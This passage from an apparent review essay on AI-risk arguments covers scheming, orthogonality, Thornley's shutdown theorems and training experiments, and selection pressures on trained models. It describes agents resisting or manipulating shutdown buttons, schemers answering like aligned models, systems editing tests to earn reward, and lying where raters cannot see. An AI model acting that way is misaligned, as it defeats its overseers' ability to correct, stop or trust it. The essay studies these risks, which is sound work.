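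Carlsmith had also distinguished a strict version of the argument from a hazy one. The strict version treats every suitable goal as equally likely. The hazy version is only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a reason to think training avoids it. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay found the strict version very weak and the hazy one somewhat stronger but still weak evidence, since we could argue just as hazily that networks will memorise. The hazy version seems reasonable as a reason not to dismiss scheming, but it can't support any particular probability.

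Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, agreed that counting functions is a mistake but said that the real argument counts settings of a network's parameters, its adjustable numbers. A huge number of settings can produce the same function. If far more settings produce adding than produce any particular way of memorising, a count of settings could favour the right answer. Turner's memo mentions evidence that this kind of count approximates the chance that training finds a given function. But to use it, we would have to know how much of the space of parameters leads to scheming, and Hubinger agreed with Turner that nobody understands that space well enough to make such arguments effectively. Hubinger also mentioned a weighting that favours functions with short programs, which Turner thought had even less to do with neural networks than counting functions does.

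### Which possibilities get how much weight

These disputes all concern the step from a share of possibilities to a probability. Under the principle of indifference, we treat possibilities as equally likely if we know nothing that favours one over another. The resulting probabilities depend on what we count as a single possibility. At the fork, we know equally little about the agent's goals however we count, but the hub's probability is 1/2 if we count actions, 3/4 if we count end states, and 1/4 if we count end states after splitting A into nine rooms of sheep.

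So a share of goals becomes a probability only if we have a reason to weight the goals that way. For trained systems, that reason has to come from facts about training and developers' aims. Thorstad offers some evidence of this kind in the 2026 paper, having asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused, for sensible moral reasons. Thorstad infers that advanced systems needn't take a badly specified goal as literally as simple game-playing agents do.

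The answer is evidence that the model understands the moral point, but it hardly helps us decide how likely scheming is, because a capable schemer would answer the same way. Thorstad also acknowledges that a system that wanted to disempower people would gain nothing by telling us.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith argues that most of the goals that would let an advanced model do well in training belong to schemers, but doesn't treat that share as the probability of getting a schemer. Carlsmith's rough personal estimate of that probability is 25 percent. It applies only to a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation. Its developers must also have trained it on long, varied, real-world tasks, using standard methods that include feedback from human raters.

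## Claims that something is possible or impossible

Counting arguments depend on the premise that a highly capable system could have almost any goal. Bostrom defended this premise in the 2012 article as the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence in this sense could devote itself to making paperclips or to human welfare.

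Arbital supports the orthogonality thesis with a thought experiment. If aliens offered us a fortune for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make enormous numbers of them. A machine could reason the same way without being paid, simply because it wanted paperclips.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis covers nearly every pairing of a goal with a level of intelligence, so a single example can't prove or refute it. A brilliant paperclip maker would show only that one pairing is possible. Bostrom also allows for exceptions by saying "more or less". A very simple mind, for example, can't have a goal too complex for it to represent, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. To refute the thesis, a critic has to show that high intelligence rules out a large range of goals.

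### What orthogonality leaves open

People sometimes conclude that an AI's goal will be arbitrary because it could have any goal. For example, someone might argue that a superintelligence could want anything and that few of the things it could want involve people, so it almost certainly won't care about people. This conclusion assumes that all possible goals are equally likely, the same assumption that caused trouble for the counting arguments. Parents can give a baby almost any name, but they choose some names far more often than others. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that what a model learns in training also guides it in unfamiliar situations. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never come across one.

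Another mistake is to infer that because any goal is possible, every goal is equally easy to build. A developer might reason that since a benevolent superintelligence is possible, they only need to program the right goal. Bostrom warns in *Superintelligence* that simple, meaningless goals are easier to program than human values. A few lines of code can count paperclips, whereas Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, doubt that anyone can formally state the difference between right and wrong without listing every case. The order of difficulty may depend on the method, though. A network trained on human writing learns a great deal about kindness and theft, and it might be quite hard to make it care only about paperclips.

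### Moral knowledge and motivation

The oldest objection to the thesis comes from moral philosophy. It depends on three claims: there are moral facts, a sufficiently intelligent being would discover them, and nobody can fully grasp that an act is wrong without being moved to avoid it. If all three are true, a superintelligence could not keep a monstrous goal, but each is controversial. Bostrom replies that even if some beliefs motivate, a stronger desire could outweigh them. A machine might also predict and plan very well without the kind of understanding that motivates.

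The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI will surpass us and escape our control relies on general intelligence, which they take to include the ability to reflect on one's goals. The orthogonality thesis relies on a narrower skill at achieving whatever goals one has. They are right to ask for consistency, but their argument doesn't show that the narrower skill is harmless. A system that could out-plan every government might be dangerous even if it never reflected on its goals.

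### Capable systems without goals

Some people hold that no system can be very capable without pursuing goals. They mainly argue that strong planning already is goal pursuit. To find a cure for a disease, a system has to search a vast number of possible actions for those that lead to the cure, anticipate obstacles and find ways round them, and it is hard to see what more pursuing a goal would involve.

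An agent would also be disposed to make the plan happen. A satnav searches for the quickest way to the airport, but does nothing to stop a driver who decides to go home. The argument rightly warns that a plan that works by disabling everyone who might interfere is dangerous to follow, whether or not the system that produced it wanted anything. But this danger comes from following the plan, so it doesn't show that every capable planner is an agent.

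A second argument is that systems with goals would beat those without. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that agents would be more useful, and would also become more intelligent because they could choose what to learn and which experiments to run. This is a claim about which systems would be selected, and it doesn't support the claim that systems without goals are impossible, because it assumes they could compete and lose.

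In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler suggests, as one alternative, that AI could reach superhuman ability as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a chip. Some of the services would develop new ones, so progress could be fast without any single system having long-range goals. The obvious difficulty is coordination, because someone has to divide a year-long project into bounded tasks and respond when things go wrong. If a machine does that, it may be the agent that the design was meant to avoid. Drexler answers that people can stay in charge and use services for advice.

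Bengio and colleagues propose a more specific candidate, the *Scientist AI*. One part would generate theories to explain its data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system could help design experiments by predicting their results, and it could check an AI agent's proposed actions and block the harmful ones. Even a pure predictor can influence events, since a forecast of who will win an election may affect the vote. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking the system about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect.

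Yoshua Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In July 2026, LawZero released a mathematical safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes two main design choices. First, the system learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so it can explain human opinions without adopting them. Second, training never rewards an answer for its consequences in the world. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to give misleading answers in a coordinated way over a long period. Training penalises misleading probabilities and doesn't reward the harm, so under the paper's assumptions it is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

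LawZero aims for a system "incapable of holding or pursuing goals of its own", but its safety case makes a weaker claim than impossibility. In its announcement, LawZero describes the case as a formal argument that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

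### What a working example would refute

Suppose someone builds a Scientist AI that designs better drugs than any human team, and no test finds evidence that it steers events. This system would refute the claim that nothing can be very capable without pursuing goals. Defenders of the claim might reply that the system pursues accuracy. But a system that pursued accuracy as an outcome would have a reason to make its own predictions come true, and LawZero's second design choice is meant to prevent that. They might also reply that designing drugs doesn't make a system *very* capable, and that the real test is running a company for a year. That would be a new claim, which the system wouldn't refute. To make their claim testable, they need to say in advance how capable a system must be and what would count as a goal.

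The example would not show what people will build. Electric cars were on American roads in the 1890s, but petrol cars dominated the next century. Bengio and colleagues themselves observe that the leading AI companies are focused on building generalist agents, and hope to persuade those companies to change course.

A good predictor would also be easy to turn into part of an agent. A short program could ask it which of a thousand actions would probably earn the most money, carry out that action and then ask again. LawZero is itself researching agentic extensions of its predictor. So a working Scientist AI would show that people have a choice about whether to build agents, but we would still need to forecast what they would choose.

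### When an agent will interfere with its off switch

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks whether we can design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems that show why this is difficult.

In the first, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Suppose the agent thinks these actions lead to shutdown with probabilities of 50, 10 and 90 percent. If staying on is worth 10 to it and shutdown is worth 4, the actions have expected utilities of 7, 9.4 and 4.6, so it tries to prevent the button from being pressed. If shutdown is worth 10 and staying on is worth 4, it tries to get the button pressed instead.

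Thornley gets this result without assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. Apart from transitivity, the theorem has five conditions:

- *Option set independence*: whether the agent prefers one lottery to another doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- *Better chances*: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers to have a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.
- *Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries*: the agent doesn't care if probability moves between two things it likes equally.
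- *Backward induction*: the agent thinks at least one step ahead and chooses in the light of what it expects to do or get next.
- *Indifference to attempted button manipulation*: the agent doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.

In this setting, the agent's choice also affects only the chance of shutdown, so the agent gives up nothing else by tampering. Under these conditions, an agent that prefers to stay on reliably tries to prevent the button from being pressed, and one that prefers to shut down reliably tries to cause it to be pressed.

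This result does not apply to an agent with no preference either way, but the second theorem suggests that such agents will be rare. Suppose an agent makes discoveries for us and can have a short or a long life, with 0 to 5 discoveries in each. It prefers more discoveries when the length is the same. If it is indifferent between a short life with 4 discoveries and a long life with 2, then it must prefer a short life with 5 to that long life. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each long life and at most one short life. There are 36 pairs of a short and a long life, and the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of them. In the other 30 or more, it prefers either the short life or the long one. The proof assumes option set independence, transitivity and complete preferences.

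The third theorem concerns agents that must give something up to tamper with the button. Suppose an agent would rather discover nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow than 50 facts today and nothing tomorrow. Suppose also that it considers a day without discoveries no better than being off. It then prefers nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to 50 facts today followed by shutdown, so it would give up 50 facts to stay on. More patient agents would give up more, and we usually want useful agents to be patient. The theorem assumes the second theorem's conditions and also that the agent cares only about what it achieves at each step and when it shuts down.

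### Reading the theorems backwards

If every agent that meets certain conditions tampers with its shutdown button, then any agent that doesn't tamper must violate at least one of those conditions. Thornley recommends reading the theorems as a list of conditions that a solution might violate. He adds that our confidence that an agent won't tamper should be no higher than our confidence that it violates at least one condition. Violating a condition isn't enough to prevent tampering, since an agent with cyclic preferences might still resist shutdown.

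A useful agent that people can always shut down would not be a counterexample to Thornley's theorems, because it would violate one of their conditions. But it would refute the claim that no such agent is possible. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on AI regulation, makes it easy to confuse the theorems with that claim. It first describes the theorems correctly as results about agents that satisfy certain conditions. It then refers to results showing that a stop "cannot be assured from inside the agent", and recommends outside controls. Such controls may well be wise, but the theorems don't rule out assuring a stop from inside an agent that violates the conditions.

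Overlooking a condition can also mislead researchers. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that accepts shutdown. Thornley (EJT on the forum LessWrong) thinks they failed because they considered only agents with complete preferences, believing that coherence arguments required this.

Several conditions look hard to drop. An agent that can't think one step ahead, or doesn't prefer better chances of getting what it wants, would be of little use. An impatient agent would give up less to tamper, but would also be less useful. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed violating option set independence by adding a correction to the agent's utility function that keeps it indifferent to the button. Soares and colleagues found several ways such an agent could still be unsafe.

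The most natural candidate is indifference to tampering, since we could train agents to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts this would work reliably. An agent might learn not to block the button but still build a decoy button, or talk people out of pressing the real one. Its dislike might also be too weak to stop it from tampering when the opportunity is unusually good. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, tries to solve this second problem by giving the agent duties that no benefit can outweigh, including a duty not to interfere with the button. But Barrington concedes that the agent would look for loopholes, so developers would still have to specify the duties precisely.

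Thorstad thinks Thornley makes the problem look harder than it is. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. Similarly, an AI system might prefer to stay on until someone asks it to stop. The request also gives the system information, since people who urgently want to stop it may have noticed that it is about to cause a disaster. Thornley argues that it is hard to build agents that always do what we want. Thorstad replies that this falls far short of showing that agents would ignore an emphatic warning and cause a catastrophe, just as a dog that sometimes disobeys isn't going to eat its owner. This is a good objection to using the theorems to forecast catastrophe, but it doesn't give the assurance Thornley is looking for, because we would have to know that the system cares about our requests.

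### Dropping complete preferences

Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to drop completeness. The agent would have preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. Training would teach it to choose randomly between lengths and then do as well as it can within the length it has chosen.

We wouldn't want an agent with no preference between a short life and a long one to choose randomly between resisting and allowing shutdown. Thornley answers that in the real world, any action leaves some chance of a short life and some chance of a long one, so the agent is choosing between gambles over the same possible lengths of life. He adds that a competent agent won't give anything up to change the odds between outcomes it has no preference between, just as you wouldn't bribe an ice-cream seller to bias the spin of a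 wheel if you had no preference between its flavours.

Suppose the agent has turned out badly and wants only paperclips:

| | If it shuts down early | If it shuts down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of time it could run, finds that allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip either way, and allows it. This comparison gives the agent a reason to allow shutdown only if resisting would require it to give something up.

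In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested the training method on simple game-playing agents and on language models. In results updated in October 2026, four fairly small language models learned to vary their choice of length while still doing good work. They also ran a harder test, in which a model could give up points to make a late shutdown more likely. In one example, doing so lowered the model's score by two points regardless of when shutdown came, but raised its expected score from 5.1 to 5.5. Compared with ordinary training, the new training reduced the share of answers in which models gave up points by 5 to 20 percentage points, but they still did so in 66 to 93 percent of answers, depending on the model. The method changes models' behavior in the intended direction, but it hasn't yet produced the reliable agent that Thornley describes.

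Such an agent might also be less useful. Thorstad considers a game that lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An agent trained to be neutral presses it about half the time, however many coins it could collect in the longer game. In reply to a similar worry, Thornley says the agent isn't making a mistake, because it doesn't prefer the longer life. That answers the charge of irrationality, but developers may still want the agent to collect more coins. Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness separately for each length, so their measure leaves out this loss. They plan to test overall performance in future work. If the loss is large, developers may decide against the method even if it works.

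## From what training rewards to what a system becomes

Thornley proposes training an unusual kind of agent, one with no preference between a short life and a long one. Many researchers expect ordinary training to instead produce a system that wastes little and works steadily towards results. Their argument is about what training selects for, so it could be right even though no theorem shows that an intelligent system must have goals.

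Selection requires variation, a score, and some way for whatever scores better to become more common. AI training meets these conditions because it varies a network's behaviour, scores it and reinforces whatever scored well. Developers don't have to choose, or even know, what the network ends up doing internally.

### Odds that move and odds that don't

Suppose a network follows strategy A some of the time and strategy B the rest. In a simple model, each training step multiplies the odds of A against B by the same factor:

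new odds = old odds × *e*^(learning rate × reward difference).

Here *e* is about 2.718, the learning rate sets how far each step moves the network, and the reward difference is A's average reward minus B's. If the learning rate and the reward difference are both 0.1, the exponent is 0.01 and the odds rise by about 1 percent a step. At that rate, the odds go from 1:1 to 100:1 in about 460 steps.

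| Starting odds of A against B | Reward difference | Steps until the odds are 100:1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.1 | 460 |
| 1:1,000,000 | 0.1 | 1,840 |
| 1:1 | 0.001 | 46,000 |
| 1:1 | 0 | Never |

A strategy that starts with a one-in-a-million share needs only four times as long to become dominant as one that starts with half, so selection can quickly make rare strategies common. But selection can only favor a strategy that earns a different reward from its rivals. Real training adjusts billions of numbers at once and doesn't follow this formula exactly, though its rewards also can't distinguish between strategies that score the same.

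Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine an agent trained to find the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. Heading for doors and heading for red things earn the same reward, so in our model training never changes the odds between these strategies. The strategies lead to different behavior only in a maze with a blue door and some other red object. If one training maze in a hundred were like that, and going to the wrong object reduced the reward by one point, the average difference in reward would be 0.01 and the odds would reach 100:1 in about 4,600 steps.

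Training can change how a network behaves in situations where it was never tested. The network uses many of the same parameters in tested and untested situations, so what it learns in the tested ones carries over to the rest. But the reward doesn't determine how it carries over, so predicting untested behaviour also requires knowing how the network generalises. Turner used such knowledge to predict that the mouse would run to the top right of the maze.

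The starting odds matter too, and for language models they may be far from even. These models first learn to predict text, and developers then refine them in post-training. Under the *persona selection model* proposed by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a language model simulates a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves. If this is right, post-training starts from characters that resemble people in human writing, not from an even spread of possible goals. Anthropic is less confident that the character fully explains the system's behavior. Post-training might also give a system goals of its own, and longer, more intensive post-training might make future systems less like characters.

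### Training out waste

In a 2021 discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky illustrated his argument for coherence with someone who pays five apples for something on Monday, trades it for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. Each trade may look reasonable, but the person ends up one apple short. Training that scores a system on how many apples it ends up with will make this pattern rarer, whether or not the system has any concept of utility. Yudkowsky thinks many such corrections add up to an imperfect version of expected-utility maximisation. He compares plans whose parts all push in the same direction to the light in a laser. He expects training to reward the general skill of making such plans because it helps with so many tasks.

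Our model supports the first part of this. If the wasteful pattern loses 0.1 points per attempt, it becomes a hundred times rarer relative to the thrifty alternative in about 460 steps. The same reasoning supports Yudkowsky's 2026 comment about circular trades, since such trades lose points.

The argument is weaker when an agent can break an axiom without lowering its score. The agent that had the egg and the album, for example, scores as well as one with complete preferences. Training therefore pushes systems to avoid the losses it measures, which doesn't require satisfying all the axioms.

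*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) leaves room for arguments from facts about humans, or about how agents get built. The apple example is an argument of that kind, so Yudkowsky is closer to Shah than the tone of their dispute suggests.

A reader asked how coherence could give a system an internal push to do anything. A defender of Yudkowsky's argument answered that researchers are searching for programs that can do many different things, and that this search favours programs that tend towards coherence. That is a good reason to expect capable programs to waste little effort once they are acting, but it doesn't establish what they would try to do or whether they would start without being asked.

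### From weak goals to strong ones

Grace begins with a system that already has something like preferences, which makes the argument easier to defend. The system may notice that its preferences conflict and reform them, its designers may reform them, or systems with fewer conflicts may outcompete it.

One of Grace's examples is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then pays $2 more for a version with morning classes, and accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for a membership that includes morning classes the user can't attend. An observer could invent a utility function that makes these choices optimal. But if the assistant in fact prefers its user to have more money, both the assistant and whoever pays the bill have a reason to change how it chooses.

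To explain why what happens inside a system matters, Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple in it. One couple is happy to sit there. The other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but we would expect only the second to drive off once its couple agrees.

Grace then asks how reform is likely to make an incoherent creature coherent. Suppose a creature will trade red balls for blue ones at any rate between ten and fifteen to one, which lets a trader exploit it. It could become coherent by settling on twelve to one, or by coming to want one exact sequence of trades. Grace guesses that the first is much more likely, because it leaves the creature wanting roughly what it wanted before. It also makes the creature more effective, since its preferences no longer work against each other. If reform usually works like this, it will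 rarely produce a twitching robot and will usually strengthen the goals a system already has.

Grace doesn't claim to know how powerful this effect is. After hundreds of thousands of years, most humans still make the inconsistent choices in the Allais experiment. Grace warns against reading too much into this, since computers have quickly done things that took humans that long. Much depends on how easily a system can detect and fix its own conflicts. Some odd preferences also create no conflict. A creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days has no internal reason to change. Its owner might have a reason to change it, though, after refusing to pay $13 for a red ball and then finding that the creature had paid $15 for one because it was Tuesday.

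### Finishing the job

Customers add another pressure, because they pay for finished work. Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance of making a fatal mistake at each step. It will finish a 100-step job 37 percent of the time, but a 1,000-step job only about once in 23,000 attempts. If the chance of a mistake falls to 0.01 percent, it will finish the longer job 90 percent of the time. Companies that want to sell month-long projects therefore have a strong incentive to build systems that stay on course, recover from setbacks and ignore distractions, which is much of what we mean by goal-directedness.

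One critic denies that this makes a system as a whole more coherent. People who want to become more capable take courses, earn money and befriend the powerful, while those who want to resolve their inner conflicts go on long walks and think about what they really want. Becoming more capable mostly requires knowledge of the world, while resolving inner conflicts mostly requires self-knowledge, and anyone with limited time has to choose between them. The critic adds that both humans and language models learn to act by accumulating a tangle of habits long before they can examine them.

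Someone in the same discussion replied that tasks require coherence, whatever minds are like. A process that carries out a complicated year-long task has to direct thousands of actions at one result, so it will look like an agent pursuing that result. The critic found this more plausible, but pointed out that the argument applies to the process of doing a particular task, not to the network that does it.

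The difference between persisting within a job and having a goal that outlasts it matters for forecasts. A removal firm works hard to complete each move without having any view about where people should live. Similarly, the same network could work on a thousand jobs at once, persist in each, and have no goal that connects them. Demand for finished jobs selects for persistence within a job. It favours a goal that outlasts the job only if that goal helps the system finish, or if customers start buying something more open-ended, such as an AI that runs a company indefinitely.

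### Being rewarded for something and wanting it

Even if training produces a system with goals, they needn't be the ones it was scored on. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is *optimised for* from what it *optimises for*. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a design that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. A trained network may be like the cap, or it may search through possible plans for those that score well by some internal standard. Hubinger and colleagues call the second kind of network a *mesa-optimiser*.

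Evolution selected both plants and people for leaving descendants. Plants carry out habits that worked in the past, while people also make plans, including plans to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this mainly as an analogy, though it does prove that selection *can* produce planners whose goals differ from what it selected for. They also assume that a network that searches will have a coherent objective. In a footnote, they call this assumption reasonable but admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having such an objective.

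*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) uses evolution to argue against the common inference that selecting systems for high reward will give us systems that want reward. Evolution selected for descendants and produced creatures that want many other things, so the inference isn't valid in general. But one counterexample doesn't show how often selection produces a system that wants what it was selected for.

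Turner's more specific argument resembles the red doors example. Suppose a developer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. A robot that wants the rubbish in the bin and a robot that wants the button pressed earn the same reward, so training selects equally for both. Turner adds that the button only changes the network so that whatever led to the press becomes more likely. If the robot was responding to rubbish at the time, the update strengthens that response.

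Some theorems prove that, under certain assumptions, a learning method must arrive at a policy that earns the most reward. Turner shows how strong these assumptions are using value iteration, which keeps a table of every state's value and passes high values back to the states that lead there. If taking cocaine were hugely rewarding and the only supply were on the other side of the world, the agent would travel there after enough updates. Real systems don't explore every possibility like this, and one that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

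If the robot can reach the button, it can earn reward by pressing it without putting any rubbish in the bin, so training becomes more likely to produce a robot that wants something other than a clean room. Turner suggests keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do. By then, a robot that wants a clean room would refuse to press it, because doing so would change what it wants. This reply depends on the robot preserving its goals, which is probable but not required.

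Real training has many such buttons. Suppose a system earns a point when its program passes a set of tests, and in one task out of twenty it can edit the tests. If editing raises its success rate on those tasks from 60 to 100 percent, it adds an average of 0.02 points per task across all tasks, and in our model the odds favour editing by 100:1 after about 2,300 steps. The system might edit because it wants reward, because it wants tests to pass, or out of a habit that involves neither. Turner also concedes that training on many different tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward, since reward is what the tasks have in common. In 2023 Turner limited the essay to methods that adjust behaviour directly. Critics reply that the systems we should worry about will choose actions by predicting their consequences, and may well aim at reward.

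Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, observe that people justify very different predictions in the same way. Some expect AIs to pursue reward, others expect a mixture of habits that depend on the situation, and others expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal. The shared justification is that a system with the predicted motivations would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours, so we can't use high reward to determine which prediction is right.

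Simplicity is one candidate for breaking the tie. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and requires no unnecessary reasoning about means. A system that wants paperclips has to work out that behaving well in training will let it make paperclips later, while a system that wants reward can skip that step. But Redwood Research finds that the same considerations support a family of related goals. In our model, the simplicity argument is about the starting odds, and it needs evidence about what networks learn easily.

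### Caring how a result comes about

The selection argument is strongest for systems that developers train on results alone. Byrnes expects powerful AI to care a great deal about results, but also considers what else it might care about. Suppose an AI wants a certain person to end up with power. It might lock that person up somewhere safe, collect as much power as it can, and hand it over years later. An AI that wants the person to keep power throughout can't do this, and would presumably accept the person's corrections. Byrnes offers this as a toy example, not as a plan for building safe AI.

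A critic doubts that such scruples would last. An AI that is averse to committing murder itself needn't build a successor with the same aversion, whereas an AI that wants more people to be alive has a reason to pass that goal on. Byrnes answers that an AI that wants the world to keep some property at every moment would pass on that desire just as easily, since it doesn't matter who maintains the property. Even a wish to be a good friend might survive, because building a robot to kill a friend would also make someone a bad friend.

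Whether training favors a scruple, such as not lying, depends on what the score covers. If only the result counts, a system with the scruple scores lower whenever breaking it would have worked better, so training selects against it. If the score also covers the steps, as when human raters mark down a lie that led to a sale, training can select for the scruple, but only where raters notice the lie. A system that lies only when nobody can tell would score at least as well as one that never lies.

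### What capable agents have to know

A theorem, as well as a selection argument, supports the claim that capable agents have world models. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals must have learned how its environment works. They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent can see everything and can get from any state to any other. The last condition excludes, for example, a drone that can crash beyond repair. The agent receives a goal, such as "reach the bank, then the doorstep", and responds to each situation with a definite action. For every goal with up to *n* stages, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

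A drone that tries to cross a windy river illustrates the proof. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, and a failure blows the drone back to where it started. We offer it a choice of two goals for its next 100 attempts: flash a red light and succeed at most 89 times, or flash a green light and succeed more than 89 times. The green goal is slightly more likely to be met, so an optimal drone flashes green. If we change 89 to 90, it flashes red. By finding where its choice switches, we learn that it crosses about 90 times in 100, without looking inside it or watching it fly.

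In general, if *P* is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, an observer can estimate it from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *P* = 0.5 and an agent that always achieves the best possible performance, goals of up to 201 stages are enough to bring the error bound down to 0.05. For an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible, goals of up to 2,001 stages are enough. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

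*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose at random. For random choices, δ has to be below one half, because a drone that tossed a fair coin between red and green would succeed at least half as often as the best drone while knowing nothing about the river. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

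This is a claim that something is required, and it holds however developers trained the agent. It does not assume the axioms of expected utility theory. Richens and colleagues contrast it with Savage's theorem, which can be used to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random.

But the theorem doesn't show that the agent has goals of its own, because we give it the goal. The drone's policy takes "succeed more than 89 times" as an input, much as a satnav takes an address, and the theorem doesn't cover what the drone does if nobody gives it a goal. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also prove that an agent needs no world model to be optimal at goals that concern only the next step.

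We also can't reverse the theorem and infer goals from knowledge. LawZero's predictor, for example, is meant to have an excellent model of the world and no goals. But an agent that meets the theorem's conditions can still do harm, because it is competent at every goal of the permitted length, including any that its user should not give it.

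## What present systems do, and what that shows

Statements 5 and 6 of the chain are about trained systems, so we can partly check them by watching how present models behave. A single run can show that a behaviour is possible. We need many runs under conditions like ordinary use to learn how often it happens, and comparisons between runs that differ in only one respect to learn why.

### Whether models' choices fit a utility function

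Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The outcomes came from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to answer A or B, and the researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders. They then looked for utilities that would fit the answers. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), and the chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is

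P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, property rights for AIs have 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick the parrot 84 percent of the time.

This description fitted larger models better. In the largest, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in 25 percent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues then asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 percent of the time.

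Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive, which is less than the four axioms require. Their evidence for completeness is that larger models answer more decisively, but a forced choice between A and B leaves no way to express a preferential gap. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, it picks each option 50 percent of the time across both orders, whether it is indifferent or has a preferential gap. To tell the two apart, we would have to improve one option slightly, as Thornley did with the Fabergé egg and the extra dollar.

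Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, did vary the options in this way, though to test consistency rather than to look for gaps. They turned 100 of the outcomes into ladders with seven rungs. On one ladder, a person feels ten minutes of happiness, ranging from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness they have ever felt. Every rung was compared 20 times with each of 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving an alligator from death. A model passes for a given ladder and alternative if it never picks a higher rung less often than a lower one.

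According to the website for *Incoherent Values?*, models that compared two rungs of the same ladder picked the better one 97.3 percent of the time on average. Against the fixed alternatives, they passed only 59.5 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 passed 41.3 percent of the time, or 58.6 percent when it could reason before answering. The smaller GPT-5.4-Mini did better both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are, and that coherence doesn't simply grow with scale.

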